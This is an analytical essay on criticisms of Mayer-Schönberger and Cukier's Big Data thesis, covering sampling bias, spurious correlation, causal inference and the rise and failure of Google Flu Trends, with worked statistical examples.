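# Criticisms of Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's Big Data thesis and how it held up

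## What the book claimed and what it warned against

*Big Data* (2013), by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, is a popular book about what people can do with very large collections of data that they could not do with small ones. Mayer-Schönberger was then professor of internet governance and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Cukier was data editor of *The Economist*. The book opens with Google Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels from the frequency of searches, and goes on to dozens of cases from business, medicine and city government. Its general lesson, the Big Data thesis, is that someone who holds nearly all the data on a subject can accept errors in them and settle for correlation, and will often do better that way than with a small, clean sample and a search for causes. Later chapters deal with the dangers, and in an Amazon interview reproduced on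 Listal, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier called themselves "the messengers of big data, not its evangelists".

### From samples to N = all

A sample is a part of a population that researchers study to learn about the whole. A poll of 1,000 people chosen at random will normally land within about three percentage points of the true figure, however large the country. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger accepted this in *The Rise of Big Data*, their adaptation of the book for *Foreign Affairs*, but pointed out that such a poll is unreliable for small subgroups. For example, if a pollster wants to know how university-educated, single Asian American women under 30 will vote, and one respondent in a hundred fits that description, the poll contains only ten of them and the margin of error grows to about thirty points. A data set that covers the whole population includes far more people from each subgroup.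 They called this approach "N = all", where N is the usual symbol for the number of cases in a study.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier used "all" in a relative sense. The economist Steven Levitt and a colleague found match-fixing in sumo wrestling using a complete record of bouts, which the book counted as big data although the file was smaller than a typical digital photograph. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also used "N = all" loosely, as with a study of mobile phone calls by the network scientist Albert-László Barabási and his team. The team found that a social network weakens but holds together when it loses people with many ties inside their own community, and falls apart when it loses people with ties outside it. Their data covered every call over four months from an operator that served about a fifth of one European country. The two writers thought this true to the spirit of N = all, although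 the data left out about four-fifths of the population and the people included were not a random sample.

Most of the book's examples use found data, meaning data left over from some other activity rather than collected to answer the question at hand. Farecast, a company founded by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, used old air fare records to predict whether ticket prices would rise or fall. Etzioni began with 12,000 prices and ended with almost 200 billion. By 2012, according to the book, the predictions were right 75% of the time and saved travellers an average of $50 a ticket.

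One of the book's boldest claims was that the old biases of samples and questionnaires disappear when machines record what people are doing anyway. Sampling bias is error that arises because some kinds of people or events are more likely than others to be recorded, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. In the month the book came out, Mayer-Schönberger made a weaker claim during a discussion at Chatham House, a London policy institute, where he said that "some" of these biases would go away. The institute published the discussion as *Tackling Global Problems with Big Data* (2013).

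### From clean data to messy data

Larger datasets are usually messier, because sensors fail, formats clash and people misspell their searches. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier advised accepting this, and gave the example of a vineyard. A grower with a single thermometer needs a good one, but a grower with a sensor on every vine can buy cheap ones, because a few wrong readings hardly affect the overall result. They added, in brackets, that the sensors must introduce no systematic bias.

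Averaging more readings reduces random errors but not a bias they all share. If a hundred sensors each err by about one degree, independently and in either direction, their average will be off by only about a tenth of a degree, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If all hundred read one degree high, their average will also be one degree high, as would the average of a million such sensors.

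The book's evidence came mostly from language. Around 2000, two Microsoft researchers, Michele Banko and Eric Brill, wanted to improve the grammar checker in Word. Algorithms for this kind of work had usually been trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained four existing ones on up to a billion, and all four improved. A simple algorithm that had been the least accurate with half a million words rose from 75% accuracy to more than 95% and became the most accurate. The algorithm that had done best with little text rose from about 86% to almost 94%, which left it the least accurate of the four.

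The book's bigger example was translation. In the 1990s IBM's Candide program learned from ten years of Canadian parliamentary transcripts in English and French, about three million sentence pairs of very high quality. It calculated which word or phrase in one language was the most likely match for a word or phrase in the other. Progress stalled after a large early improvement. In 2006 Google applied the statistical approach to whatever translations it could find, including company websites, official documents and scanned books. These came to billions of pages of very uneven quality. Google's translations were better than IBM's, though still far from perfect, and by mid-2012 the service covered more than sixty languages.

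Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier credited the data, rather than a cleverer algorithm, for the improvement of Google's translation system over IBM's. Banko and Brill's experiment is good evidence for the value of quantity because they held the algorithms fixed and changed only the amount of text, but they did not set out to compare dirty text with clean. Google's text was dirty, but about a decade of other changes in computing separates its system from IBM's, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the data.

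### From causation to correlation

Two things correlate when they tend to vary together, whatever the reason. The first causes the second if changing the first would change the second. A falling barometer reading correlates with storms, but moving the needle back up would not prevent a storm.

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger thought that correlation was enough for many practical purposes. In their account, the delivery company UPS puts sensors on vehicle parts and looks for patterns of heat or vibration that have preceded past failures. Mechanics can then replace a part at a convenient time, before the van breaks down. Engineers can't learn from the data why the part is failing, but they do learn where to look. Researchers in Canada were similarly monitoring 16 vital signs in premature babies, collecting more than 1,000 data points per second, to look for small changes that come before an infection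 shows. New York also used correlations to decide which buildings to inspect first.

One example in the book is different because it depends on causation, though Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier did not treat it differently. They wrote that if millions of medical records showed that cancer patients who take a certain combination of aspirin and orange juice go into remission, the exact cause might matter less than the patients' survival. UPS saves its van whether the vibration damages the part or only accompanies the damage, but a patient who starts taking aspirin and juice benefits only if the combination causes the remission. If the patients who took it were healthier to begin with, the correlation would be just as strong, but taking the combination would not help.

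Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier put their thesis in strong slogans but qualified them, sometimes in the same sentence. They wrote that big data is about "what, not why" and that society will have to shed some of its "obsession for causality". In the most extreme line, quoted by the review site Mal Warwick on Books, they called the ideal of identifying causal mechanisms "a self-congratulatory illusion". But they also wrote that "Causality won't be discarded, but it is being knocked off its pedestal", and that knowing what, without knowing why, is "often" good enough. In *Foreign Affairs* they gave up the quest for causes only "in many instances", called knowledge of causes "desirable" and wrote that "We still need statistics". There they used "illusion" for causes that people wrongly believe they have found, rather than for the ideal of finding them. In the book, they kept controlled experiments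 for cases such as the design of a critical aircraft part, and expected correlations to show researchers where causes might be worth looking for.

The thesis is hard to dispute if each "often" is taken seriously, since no statistician denies that correlations are sometimes useful. The disagreement is over how often they are useful and whether a user can identify those cases beforehand. The authors were optimistic on both counts. When a questioner at Chatham House raised spurious correlations, which arise by chance or from some third factor, Mayer-Schönberger agreed that the danger was real but judged people's causal beliefs to be far more prone to error. He also said, mistakenly, that mathematics has no way of expressing a causal relationship. Statisticians and computer scientists had been working with notations for causal relationships for decades.

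### Anderson's "end of theory"

Critics often merged the thesis with an older and more radical one. In *The End of Theory*, an essay for *Wired*, which he edited, Anderson (2008) argued that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and "correlation supersedes causation". Google ranked web pages by counting the links to them, without knowing why one page was better than another, and Anderson thought scientists should learn from this. He wrote that the old routine of hypothesis, model and test was "becoming obsolete". His best example was the biologist J. Craig Venter, who discovered thousands of species by sequencing DNA from sea water. Venter could say almost nothing about them, and each was a statistical blip unlike anything else in the database.

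Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier credited Anderson with raising the right questions but rejected his answer. They replied that big data is "founded on theory", because analysts rely on statistics, mathematics and computer science throughout. This conceded less than it seems to, because Anderson had wanted to dispense with theories about the subject matter, such as why people fall ill or buy things. On those theories they were closer to him, since they thought big data might offer fresh insights precisely because it is not weighed down by the assumptions of a particular field. Unlike Anderson, they kept a place for causal research, and they argued mainly about everyday decisions, while he wrote about science. A critic on an LSE blog missed the difference and wrote that in Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's world "sampling, exactitude, and the pursuit of causality will no longer be issues".

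### The warnings

The authors argued that the usual privacy protections were failing, because people cannot meaningfully consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet and because removing names from records no longer keeps them anonymous. But they told Amazon's interviewer that another problem had come to worry them much more.

The authors warned against penalties based on propensity, their term for treating someone as culpable for an act that is only a prediction. *Should We Use Big Data To Punish Crimes Before They're Committed?*, an extract from the book in Popular Science, begins with the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest a man for a murder he is about to commit. The authors saw "seedlings" of this in real life. Parole boards in more than half of US states used data-based predictions in deciding whom to release. Some police forces had taken up predictive policing, which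 uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved, and directs officers accordingly. The Department of Homeland Security was testing a system to spot would-be terrorists from their vital signs and body language. The department reported 70% accuracy, but the authors asked what that figure could mean if the test subjects had been told to play terrorists.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier expected prevention to lead to punishment. If police merely step in, the person can try again without penalty, so the authorities will want to hold him responsible and deter others. *Big Data* argues that this would be wrong even with very good predictions, because a person must have done something before anyone can hold him to account, and because there remains a chance, however small, that he would have chosen otherwise. Evidence can help test whether prevention leads to punishment, but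 it cannot settle the moral question. Some of the book's examples are also closer to *Minority Report* than others. A parole board deals with someone whom a court has already convicted, and the prediction affects how long he stays in prison.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier did not object in principle to using predictions for prevention, and even hoped that big data would make profiling less discriminatory. But they thought that help could easily become a penalty. If a social worker visits a teenager because a system has marked him as a likely shoplifter, he "will feel stigmatized in the eyes of others" and in his own.

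The book's other warning is against the "dictatorship of data," in which people base decisions on numbers that are too poor or too narrow to support them. MIT Technology Review's *The Dictatorship of Data*, which the authors adapted from the book, illustrates this with Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense during the escalation in Vietnam. He used the number of enemy dead as a proxy for progress. The count was a poor guide to who was winning what the authors called a war of wills, and McNamara's interest in it gave units a reason to inflate it. When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed America's generals for a book in 1977, only 2% thought the body count was a valid way to measure progress.

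Their second case is Google, which kept asking job applicants for their school test scores and university grades long after its own studies had found no correlation between these and performance at work. Better use of data would have corrected that mistake. The authors complained that people feel bound by a number even when they have good reason to suspect that something is wrong.

### The remedies

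At Chatham House, Mayer-Schönberger proposed shifting the burden of protecting privacy from the person who clicks "agree" to the organisation that uses the data. Companies would be free to reuse the data they hold but would be accountable, even legally liable, for what they do with it. He and his co-author also wanted a guarantee of human agency to prevent people from being penalised for what they are likely to do. Governments would hold people responsible only for past actions, and would not rely solely on big data even in judging those.

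*With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences that no human can understand*, another extract, raised the worry that nobody would be able to trace how a system had reached its predictions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin could explain to managers at the power company Con Edison why her program sent inspectors to one manhole before another, because she had started from 106 predictors. Had she started from 601, most of them carrying tiny weights, she might have been unable to explain it. The authors' most original proposal was a profession of "algorithmists", who would address this problem by examining the choice of data, the models and the interpretation of results, much as auditors examine accounts. Some would work inside companies and take complaints from people who felt wronged. Others would be external, brought in by a client, court or regulator, and would have access to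 the algorithm and the data in a dispute. The authors hoped that this "market-oriented approach" would head off more intrusive regulation.

### Claims and warnings to test

The authors' "often" has to become something more definite before evidence can count against it. Put more sharply than they put them, their main claims and warnings are these:

- Very large data sets, even when some people are missing from them, describe a population more accurately than small random samples do.
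- Adding more data of uneven quality improves results by more than the extra errors cost.
- Systems that rely on correlation alone go on predicting well for years after their launch, and do better than simple methods with less data.
- People who act on a correlation without knowing its cause usually get the result that they wanted.
- Police, courts and other authorities come to penalise people for acts that a system has only predicted.
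- Organisations go on obeying numbers that they have good reason to doubt, and do serious harm by it.

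## Objections from statistics and the theory of causation

Statistical theory bears directly on the book's claims about data size and correlation. Critics raised most of the objections below within a year or two after the book came out.

### Who is missing from the data

The economist and journalist Tim Harford retold the standard cautionary tale about large samples in *Big Data: Are we making a big mistake?* (2014). In 1936 the magazine *The Literary Digest* set out to poll 10 million Americans by post, about a quarter of the electorate, and got 2.4 million replies. It forecast that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 55% to 41%, but Roosevelt won by 61% to 37%. The pollster George Gallup, who reportedly interviewed about 3,000 people, had forecast a comfortable Roosevelt win. The *Digest* took its addresses from car registrations and telephone directories, which in 1936 over-represented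 the well-off, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply.

A defender of the book could answer that 2.4 million replies are still a sample, whereas N = all does away with sampling. Harford accepted this for an election count, which includes every vote, but doubted that much found data is as complete. Boston's Street Bump app, for example, uses a phone's motion sensor to report potholes while its owner drives. It can record every bump from every phone that runs it, yet the resulting map favours young, affluent areas, where more people own smartphones. Harford gave no count of the potholes it missed, so the example shows how the bias arises but not how large it was. He quoted the data analyst Kaiser Fung, who called N = all "an assumption rather than a fact", and Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who had warned of hidden biases in found data. Crawford and danah boyd had already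 published sceptical "provocations" in 2011, which Lin (2015) counted among the generally negative responses to data-driven social science.

Other critics found gaps in data sets that look complete. In *The rise of big data, big brother* (2013), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who blogs as mathbabe, discussed Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's example of election-night polls. She pointed out that even a poll of everyone leaving the polling stations misses the people who did not vote. Berendt, in *Big Capta, Bad Science* (2015), noted that all the queries ever typed into Google are still a sample, because they come only from people who use Google.

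How much harm do the missing people do? For averages, the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out an exact answer in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018):

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average among the people in the data minus the average in the whole population. Here f is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread, and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and having a high value. If ρ is zero, the people in the data have the same average as everyone else.

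The formula follows from algebra, assuming only that the recorded values are true. The error equals the covariance between presence in the data and the value, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two variables' standard deviations. Presence is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the formula's middle term.

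Meng described what he called the Big Data Paradox as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In his example, a researcher has answers from 2.3 million of the roughly 230 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, so f is 1%. Half the population supports a candidate, so σ is 0.5. Meng set ρ at 0.005, about the value he had estimated for Trump voters' tendency not to report their choice in a large election survey. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is also the typical error of a random sample of about 400 people. But if the researcher treats the 2.3 million answers as a random sample, the usual calculation gives a margin of error below a tenth of a point.

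The size of the equivalent random sample is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². With ρ at 0.05, still a weak correlation, data on half the population are equivalent to a random sample of 400. Data on a fifth of it, the share in Barabási's phone records, are equivalent to a sample of 100. This does not undermine his team's finding, because they were not estimating a national average, but it shows how far a fifth of a population can be from all of it. The error disappears when f reaches 100%, so the book is right about complete records such as that of sumo bouts. Many of its other examples, such as UPS's vans, involve predictions about individual cases, which Meng left for a separate paper.

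Official counts of Covid vaccinations let researchers check the accuracy of large surveys. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. Its estimate in April was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high by May. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from randomly selected addresses by the polling company Ipsos, was off by about 4 points.

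Bradley and colleagues traced part of the error to education and race. People without a college degree were less likely to have had the vaccine, and the Facebook survey had too few of them. The Census Bureau adjusted its results for education and race and was still off by more than ten percentage points, so adjusting for these factors does not always correct the error.

The results also count against the book's best argument for size, that large data sets can describe small groups. In March the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 16 percentage points in the average state, and its ranking of the states matched the official one poorly, though it matched much better by May. These were surveys rather than found data, but the book's claim about size does not depend on that difference.

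At Chatham House, Mayer-Schönberger claimed only that some selection biases would go away. Five years later, he and Ingelsson wrote in *Big Data and Medicine* (2018) that comprehensive collection "does not mitigate all selection bias", since researchers still decide what to collect. They defended complete data with the sumo case, in which match-fixing was so concentrated that a random sample of bouts missed it. That is a good reason to want a complete record when looking for something rare. But the vaccine surveys are a clear counterexample to their claim that "using more routinely trumps using less".

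### Matches that arise by chance

Suppose an analyst tests a million candidate predictors that are unrelated to the outcome and keeps any whose match would arise by chance only once in 10,000 tries. About 100 will pass. If the analyst also tests 20 real predictors and all of them pass, about five out of six of the predictors kept will still be false. The search behind Google Flu Trends covered 50 million terms.

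An analyst who tests many patterns is likely to find some that look significant only by chance, which statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. Statisticians can correct for it if they know how many patterns the analyst tried, but Harford pointed out that companies rarely open their data to outsiders.

Gerd Antes, then scientific director of Cochrane Germany, part of an international network that reviews medical evidence, angrily singled out the book in *Medicine in Data Intoxication*. He complained that when Mayer-Schönberger said big data would save lives, the interviewer failed to ask how many it would threaten. Antes argued that even correct additional data can make matters worse, because real effects become harder to find among the false ones. He expected "cherry-picking on an industrial scale". As evidence he cited Google Flu Trends and IBM's Watson, which a Houston cancer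 centre had dropped after spending $62 million. Both big data projects failed, but he did not show that chance correlations caused either failure.

Adding more variables about the same patients makes this problem worse, because each one is another chance for a false match, but adding more patients makes the false matches weaker. With 100 patients, an unrelated variable needs a correlation of nearly 0.4 to pass the 1-in-10,000 test, and an analyst could easily mistake that for something important. With a million patients, a correlation of 0.004 is enough to pass, but anyone who looks at its size will see that it is useless for most purposes.

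This gives some support to Mayer-Schönberger's reply at Chatham House that spurious correlations are arguably a greater danger in small data than in big data. But his own reason was that small samples may suffer from biased collection. That does not address correlations that arise by chance, and large data sets have biases too.

Mayer-Schönberger and Ingelsson drew a better reply from genetics. Before 2005, researchers chose a gene they had reason to suspect and tested whether it was linked to a disease or trait. They published thousands of such studies, but very few of the results held up. Researchers then began searching the whole genome without a prior hypothesis and found thousands of links that held up. Many of these genome-wide studies combined very different groups of people and used crude measures such as body mass index, so they also support the book's claim that a large amount of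 messy data can be more useful than a small amount of clean data.

The geneticists succeeded because they set a strict threshold for a hit and checked their hits in new groups of people. Their customary threshold is about 5 in 100 million, so a search through a million unrelated candidates will produce a false hit only about one time in twenty. Mayer-Schönberger and Ingelsson did warn against over-fitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in the data at hand.

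### Predicting a fire and preventing one

The book's New York example shows both the uses and the limits of correlation. *Big Data in the Big Apple* (Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, 2013), an extract published by Slate, describes the work of Mike Flowers, the city's first director of analytics. New York had 200 inspectors to handle about 25,000 complaints a year about illegal conversions, homes that landlords have divided into many small units. Flowers's team combined records from 19 agencies on all 900,000 property lots and compared them with five years of fire data to identify the most urgent complaints.

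Team members also went out with the inspectors. One veteran was sure a certain building would be fine, and they worked out that he had noticed its new brickwork, which suggested the owner cared about the place. External brickwork needs a city permit, so the team added permits to the model, and its predictions improved.

Suppose that well-kept buildings have a 1% risk of fire and neglected ones 5%, that owners of well-kept buildings take out more permits for brickwork, and that the brickwork itself has no effect on fires. The city could then use the permits to help predict which buildings are more likely to burn, but it could not prevent fires by encouraging owners to do brickwork.

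| | With permit | Fires | Without permit | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well kept | 600 | 6 | 400 | 4 |
| Neglected | 100 | 5 | 900 | 45 |
| All | 700 | 11 (1.6%) | 1,300 | 49 (3.8%) |

An inspector who knows only about the permits should first visit the buildings without one, since they burn more than twice as often. But if the city forced every owner to renew the brickwork, the same buildings would be neglected and there would still be 60 fires. The permit would also no longer help predict fires, because every building would have one.

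Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) that many public decisions are like the inspector's. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A forecast is also enough in the UPS example, but the book's aspirin and orange juice example depends on cause and effect.

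However, the New York team used ideas about causes to decide what to put into its model, even though the model did not need them to make predictions. *Illegal Conversions*, by the city's analytics office (MODA), explains that after the inspector's remark, analysts looked for signs of a landlord's care or financial distress. Flowers gave a causal reason for using tax liens when he told Computerwoche that a landlord who is broke will neglect the building.

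There is little evidence that the model worked. MODA reports a 60-day trial in Queens and says the model "has been credited" with finding the most dangerous buildings in fewer inspections, but gives no figures or comparison group.

The difference between the inspector's question and the city's can also be expressed mathematically, in the kind of form that Mayer-Schönberger had said did not exist. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(fire | permit) for the risk among buildings that happen to have a permit, and P(fire | do(permit)) for the risk if someone made every building have one. In the invented case, P(fire | permit) is 1.6%, because six-sevenths of the permit holders are well-kept buildings. P(fire | do(permit)) is the average of the risks for each kind of building, weighted by that kind's share of all buildings. Half are well kept and half neglected, so it is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 ×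 5%, or 3%, the same as the risk with no policy.

The calculation requires the causal assumption that care affects both permits and fires. More records of the same kind cannot show whether that assumption is true, because different causal relationships can produce exactly the same records.

Correlations can also fail when nobody acts on them, because circumstances change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about coping with such changes. An "agent" in the theorem is anything that sees some facts, makes a decision and gets a score, such as a doctor or a computer program. Someone changes the agent's surroundings, for instance by moving the doctor to a ward where every patient has had a certain drug, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then decide without practice. If it makes the best possible decision after every change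 of this kind, and after every random mixture of such changes, a full causal model of whatever affects its score can be recovered from its decisions.

The proof shows how to extract the model by adjusting the mixture of changes until the agent switches from one decision to another. At that point the two decisions must be equally good, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough switching points determine all of these probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the extracted model is slightly wrong and may miss some weak causal links.

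The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. It also covers only decisions that do not alter the surroundings, such as a forecast of which building will burn. A system that faces only a few kinds of change may need less causal knowledge, and one in a stable setting may need none. But a system that must cope with every kind of change cannot rely on correlation alone. The theorem applies to the system and not to its owner, who may not know what causal model it contains.

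A follow-up paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, extends the theorem to decisions that affect the surroundings. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two colleagues considered new goals instead of new surroundings. They showed that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals requiring many steps must have learned to predict the results of its actions, while an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have.

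### Mayer-Schönberger's later statements

In an interview with Chan (2014) for the website Dataconomy, Mayer-Schönberger denied having argued that causality no longer mattered. Much as the book had, he described correlation as a first step that helps researchers decide which causes to investigate.

Mayer-Schönberger and Ingelsson were more specific in their 2018 paper. They wrote that causes are unlikely to be central to prediction and diagnosis, but that causal understanding "will continue to be crucial" for much of drug development. This is close to the distinction between the umbrella and the rain dance, but hard to reconcile with the aspirin and orange juice example. They also mentioned "recent advances" in expressing causality mathematically, citing a 2009 edition of Pearl's *Causality* that was already four years old when Mayer-Schönberger said that no such mathematics existed.

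The paper still failed to distinguish knowing that a treatment works, which doctors need, from knowing its mechanism, which they can do without. It used the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made staff at a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in chlorine. Deaths fell sharply, but many doctors rejected the practice because his explanation was wrong. Mayer-Schönberger and Ingelsson presented this as an example of the value of correlation. But Semmelweis had changed something and watched what happened, which is evidence of cause and effect even though he did not know the mechanism.

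In *Framers* (2021), Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt praised people's ability to think with mental models, including models of cause and effect. Penguin, in its description of the book, writes that we are always told "that humans make bad decisions and that more data is better", and calls this backwards. Three years earlier, Mayer-Schönberger had written that using more data routinely beats using less.

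Reviewers who compared the two books interpreted the change differently. Morgan (2022), in *In the frame*, a review for *The Psychologist*, took *Framers* as reassurance that big data is "merely an aide" to human thought. Schleicher (2021), writing for the bookseller Porchlight, saw nothing in *Big Data* that needed retracting and called it "still one of the most prescient" books on its subject. Harford, who in 2014 had attacked the claims made for big data, praised *Framers* in a cover blurb.

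Mayer-Schönberger changed his emphasis on causation more than his general view of it, since the 2013 book already allowed for causal research. He did concede two points, on the mathematics of causation and the need for causal knowledge in developing treatments, but did not acknowledge in the 2018 paper that he had previously disagreed.

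## Google Flu Trends and later forecasting systems

Google Flu Trends was a practical test of the Big Data thesis because its estimates could be checked against figures the government published later. Mayer-Schönberger's book, which opens with Flu Trends, came out in March 2013, two months after the system's largest error.

### How the model worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses reports from a network of doctors to publish the weekly percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figure comes out one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues tried to estimate the same percentage with a delay of about one day.

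The Google Flu Trends team took the 50 million most common Google searches made by Americans between 2003 and 2008 and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. For each of nine regions they had 128 weeks of official flu figures, or 1,152 data points in all. They tested every search term separately in every region, which meant fitting 450 million models. Each model was fitted to three-quarters of the weeks and scored on the remaining quarter, and the team then ranked the terms by their average score.

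Next they added up the searches for the highest-ranked terms, trying different numbers of terms. The best fit came from the top 45, and the fit dropped steeply when they included the 81st, "oscar nominations". One equation then linked these searches to visits to the doctor:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the 45 terms' share of all searches, and ε is the error. The logit of a proportion p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and using it keeps the estimates between 0% and 100%. The team estimated β₀ and β₁ from the 1,152 points and used the same values everywhere. If β₁ were 1, doubling the odds that a search is for one of the 45 terms would double the odds that a visit is for flu-like illness. On 42 later weeks that the team had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

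The selection required no knowledge of flu, but the model was not entirely free of theory. Critics later wrote that the engineers had weeded out seasonal terms such as "high school basketball". The paper by Ginsberg and colleagues instead describes a cut-off after the top 45 terms, all of which were related to flu, while 19 of the next 55 were not. Ginsberg's team did use their knowledge of flu as a check, since they would have doubted the method if the top terms had seemed unrelated to it.

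### Overfitting and the missed pandemic

Google's engineers chose from 50 million search terms, so their model could overfit by matching chance patterns even though its final equation had only two numbers to estimate. The 1,152 data points also held less information than that many independent points would, because they covered only four winters and flu tends to rise in all nine regions at around the same time of year. Any search that peaks in winter will match such figures fairly well, whether or not it has anything to do with illness. The test on later weeks could not reveal this problem, because those weeks contained another ordinary winter flu season.

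In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, began spreading out of season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) report in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that official figures for this first wave peaked at 2.7% of visits and Google's at 1.5%. Google's estimates picked up only 3% of the wave, measured as illness above the normal level for the time of year.

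*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that people were searching less for complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which made up 48% of the search volume in the model. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures, but flu symptoms of all kinds made up only 8% of the volume. Both kinds of search had matched the official figures in ordinary winters, so past data gave the engineers little reason to prefer one to the other, though thinking about why people search might have led them to prefer symptoms.

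Google replaced the model in September 2009, using data that included the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 search terms, only 11 of them from the old one, and searches about flu symptoms now made up 69% of the search volume. Olson and colleagues describe the choice of extra terms as partly qualitative, so human judgement played a larger part than before. Cook and colleagues wrote that Google would update the model every year, but the next update came in 2013.

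### The overestimates and the closure

In the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, but the official figure was 4.52%. The political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues examined Google's record in *Science* and in a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). They found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

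They also compared Google's estimates with simpler ones. Google's mean absolute error, the average size of its errors regardless of direction, was 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only older official figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and adding Google's estimates to that model reduced the error to 0.232. The searches therefore contained useful information even while the system was failing. An overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next, and standard statistical methods could have corrected much of this error.

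Google said that heavy news coverage of flu had led worried people to search for it, which inflated the system's estimates (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, *Google Disease Trends*, 2013). The engineers had built a filter for sudden surges in searches, but they designed it for surges of three to seven days, and this one lasted all season.

Lazer and colleagues thought this explanation insufficient, because the overestimates had begun well before that winter. In the first week of 2012 Google's estimate was already about 65% too high, though few people noticed because flu levels were low. They added that the 2009 model had coped with the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009. But this argument is weaker because Google had fitted the model to data from both periods, and Cook and colleagues had left the two weeks of most intense coverage out of their evaluation.

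Lazer's team suspected that changes to Google's search engine had contributed to the errors in its flu estimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". If someone looks up flu and Google suggests a search for flu treatments, the number of such searches can rise without anyone else falling ill. The team found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors in Google's flu estimates. This is suggestive, but outsiders could not test the explanation properly because Google kept its list of search terms secret. Google had reason to do so, because searches for one of the terms went up when *The New York Times* printed it in 2008.

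Google revised the model in 2013, but its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and about 30% too high at the peak. In 2014 Google decided to add CDC data to the model, its engineer Christian Stefansen told Medical Economics. Google closed the service in August 2015 without giving a reason.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, offered a partial defence. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so officials never had the final figures when they needed them. Even leaving out 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first-released figures. But when Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates using recent official data and added them to a forecasting model, the model's mean squared error fell by about a fifth for forecasts one to four weeks ahead. They thought critics had judged the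 system against a goal its developers never set, and Ginsberg and colleagues had indeed written that it was not meant to replace traditional surveillance.

Kandula and Shaman's results give less support to the book's argument that large data sets are especially good for describing small groups. Google's errors were much larger for individual states than for the regions containing them, and they tended to be larger in states with fewer people.

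### The authors' replies

In *Foreign Affairs*, Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger wrote that the size of Google's data "more than compensated for its messiness". They conceded that the system might have overestimated flu the previous December, which they called a reminder that predictions are only probabilities. But chance errors should fall on both sides of the true value, and nearly all of Google's were overestimates. They made a better point when they noted that search behaviour keeps changing and that media reports can influence it.

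At Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's Chatham House discussion, a questioner brought up the error, and Cukier suggested that the official count might be the wrong one. In a weak economy, he said, sick people might go to work instead of to a clinic. He called his own answer "flippant". It contains some truth, since the CDC counts visits to doctors, not infections. But Google had built its model to predict those visits, and its engineers called the CDC data the "source of truth".

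Mayer-Schönberger and Ingelsson gave a more serious diagnosis in 2018. They wrote that people's search habits had changed as more of them went online and moved to mobile phones, while Google kept using a model built on pre-2009 data. They concluded that a static model is wrong for something that changes. Their account leaves out the 2009 revision, although it was the revised model that badly overestimated flu.

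They also wrote that accuracy "improved significantly" when Google's engineers used more recent data. In Copeland and colleagues' figures for the worst week, retraining the same model on data up to 2012 lowered its estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%, still about 80% above the official figure. A different statistical method brought it down to 5.82%, so old data were only part of the problem. The original model added up all the searches, so a surge in one popular term could push up the whole estimate, whereas the new method gave each term its own weight.

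### Updating and the one-data-point rule

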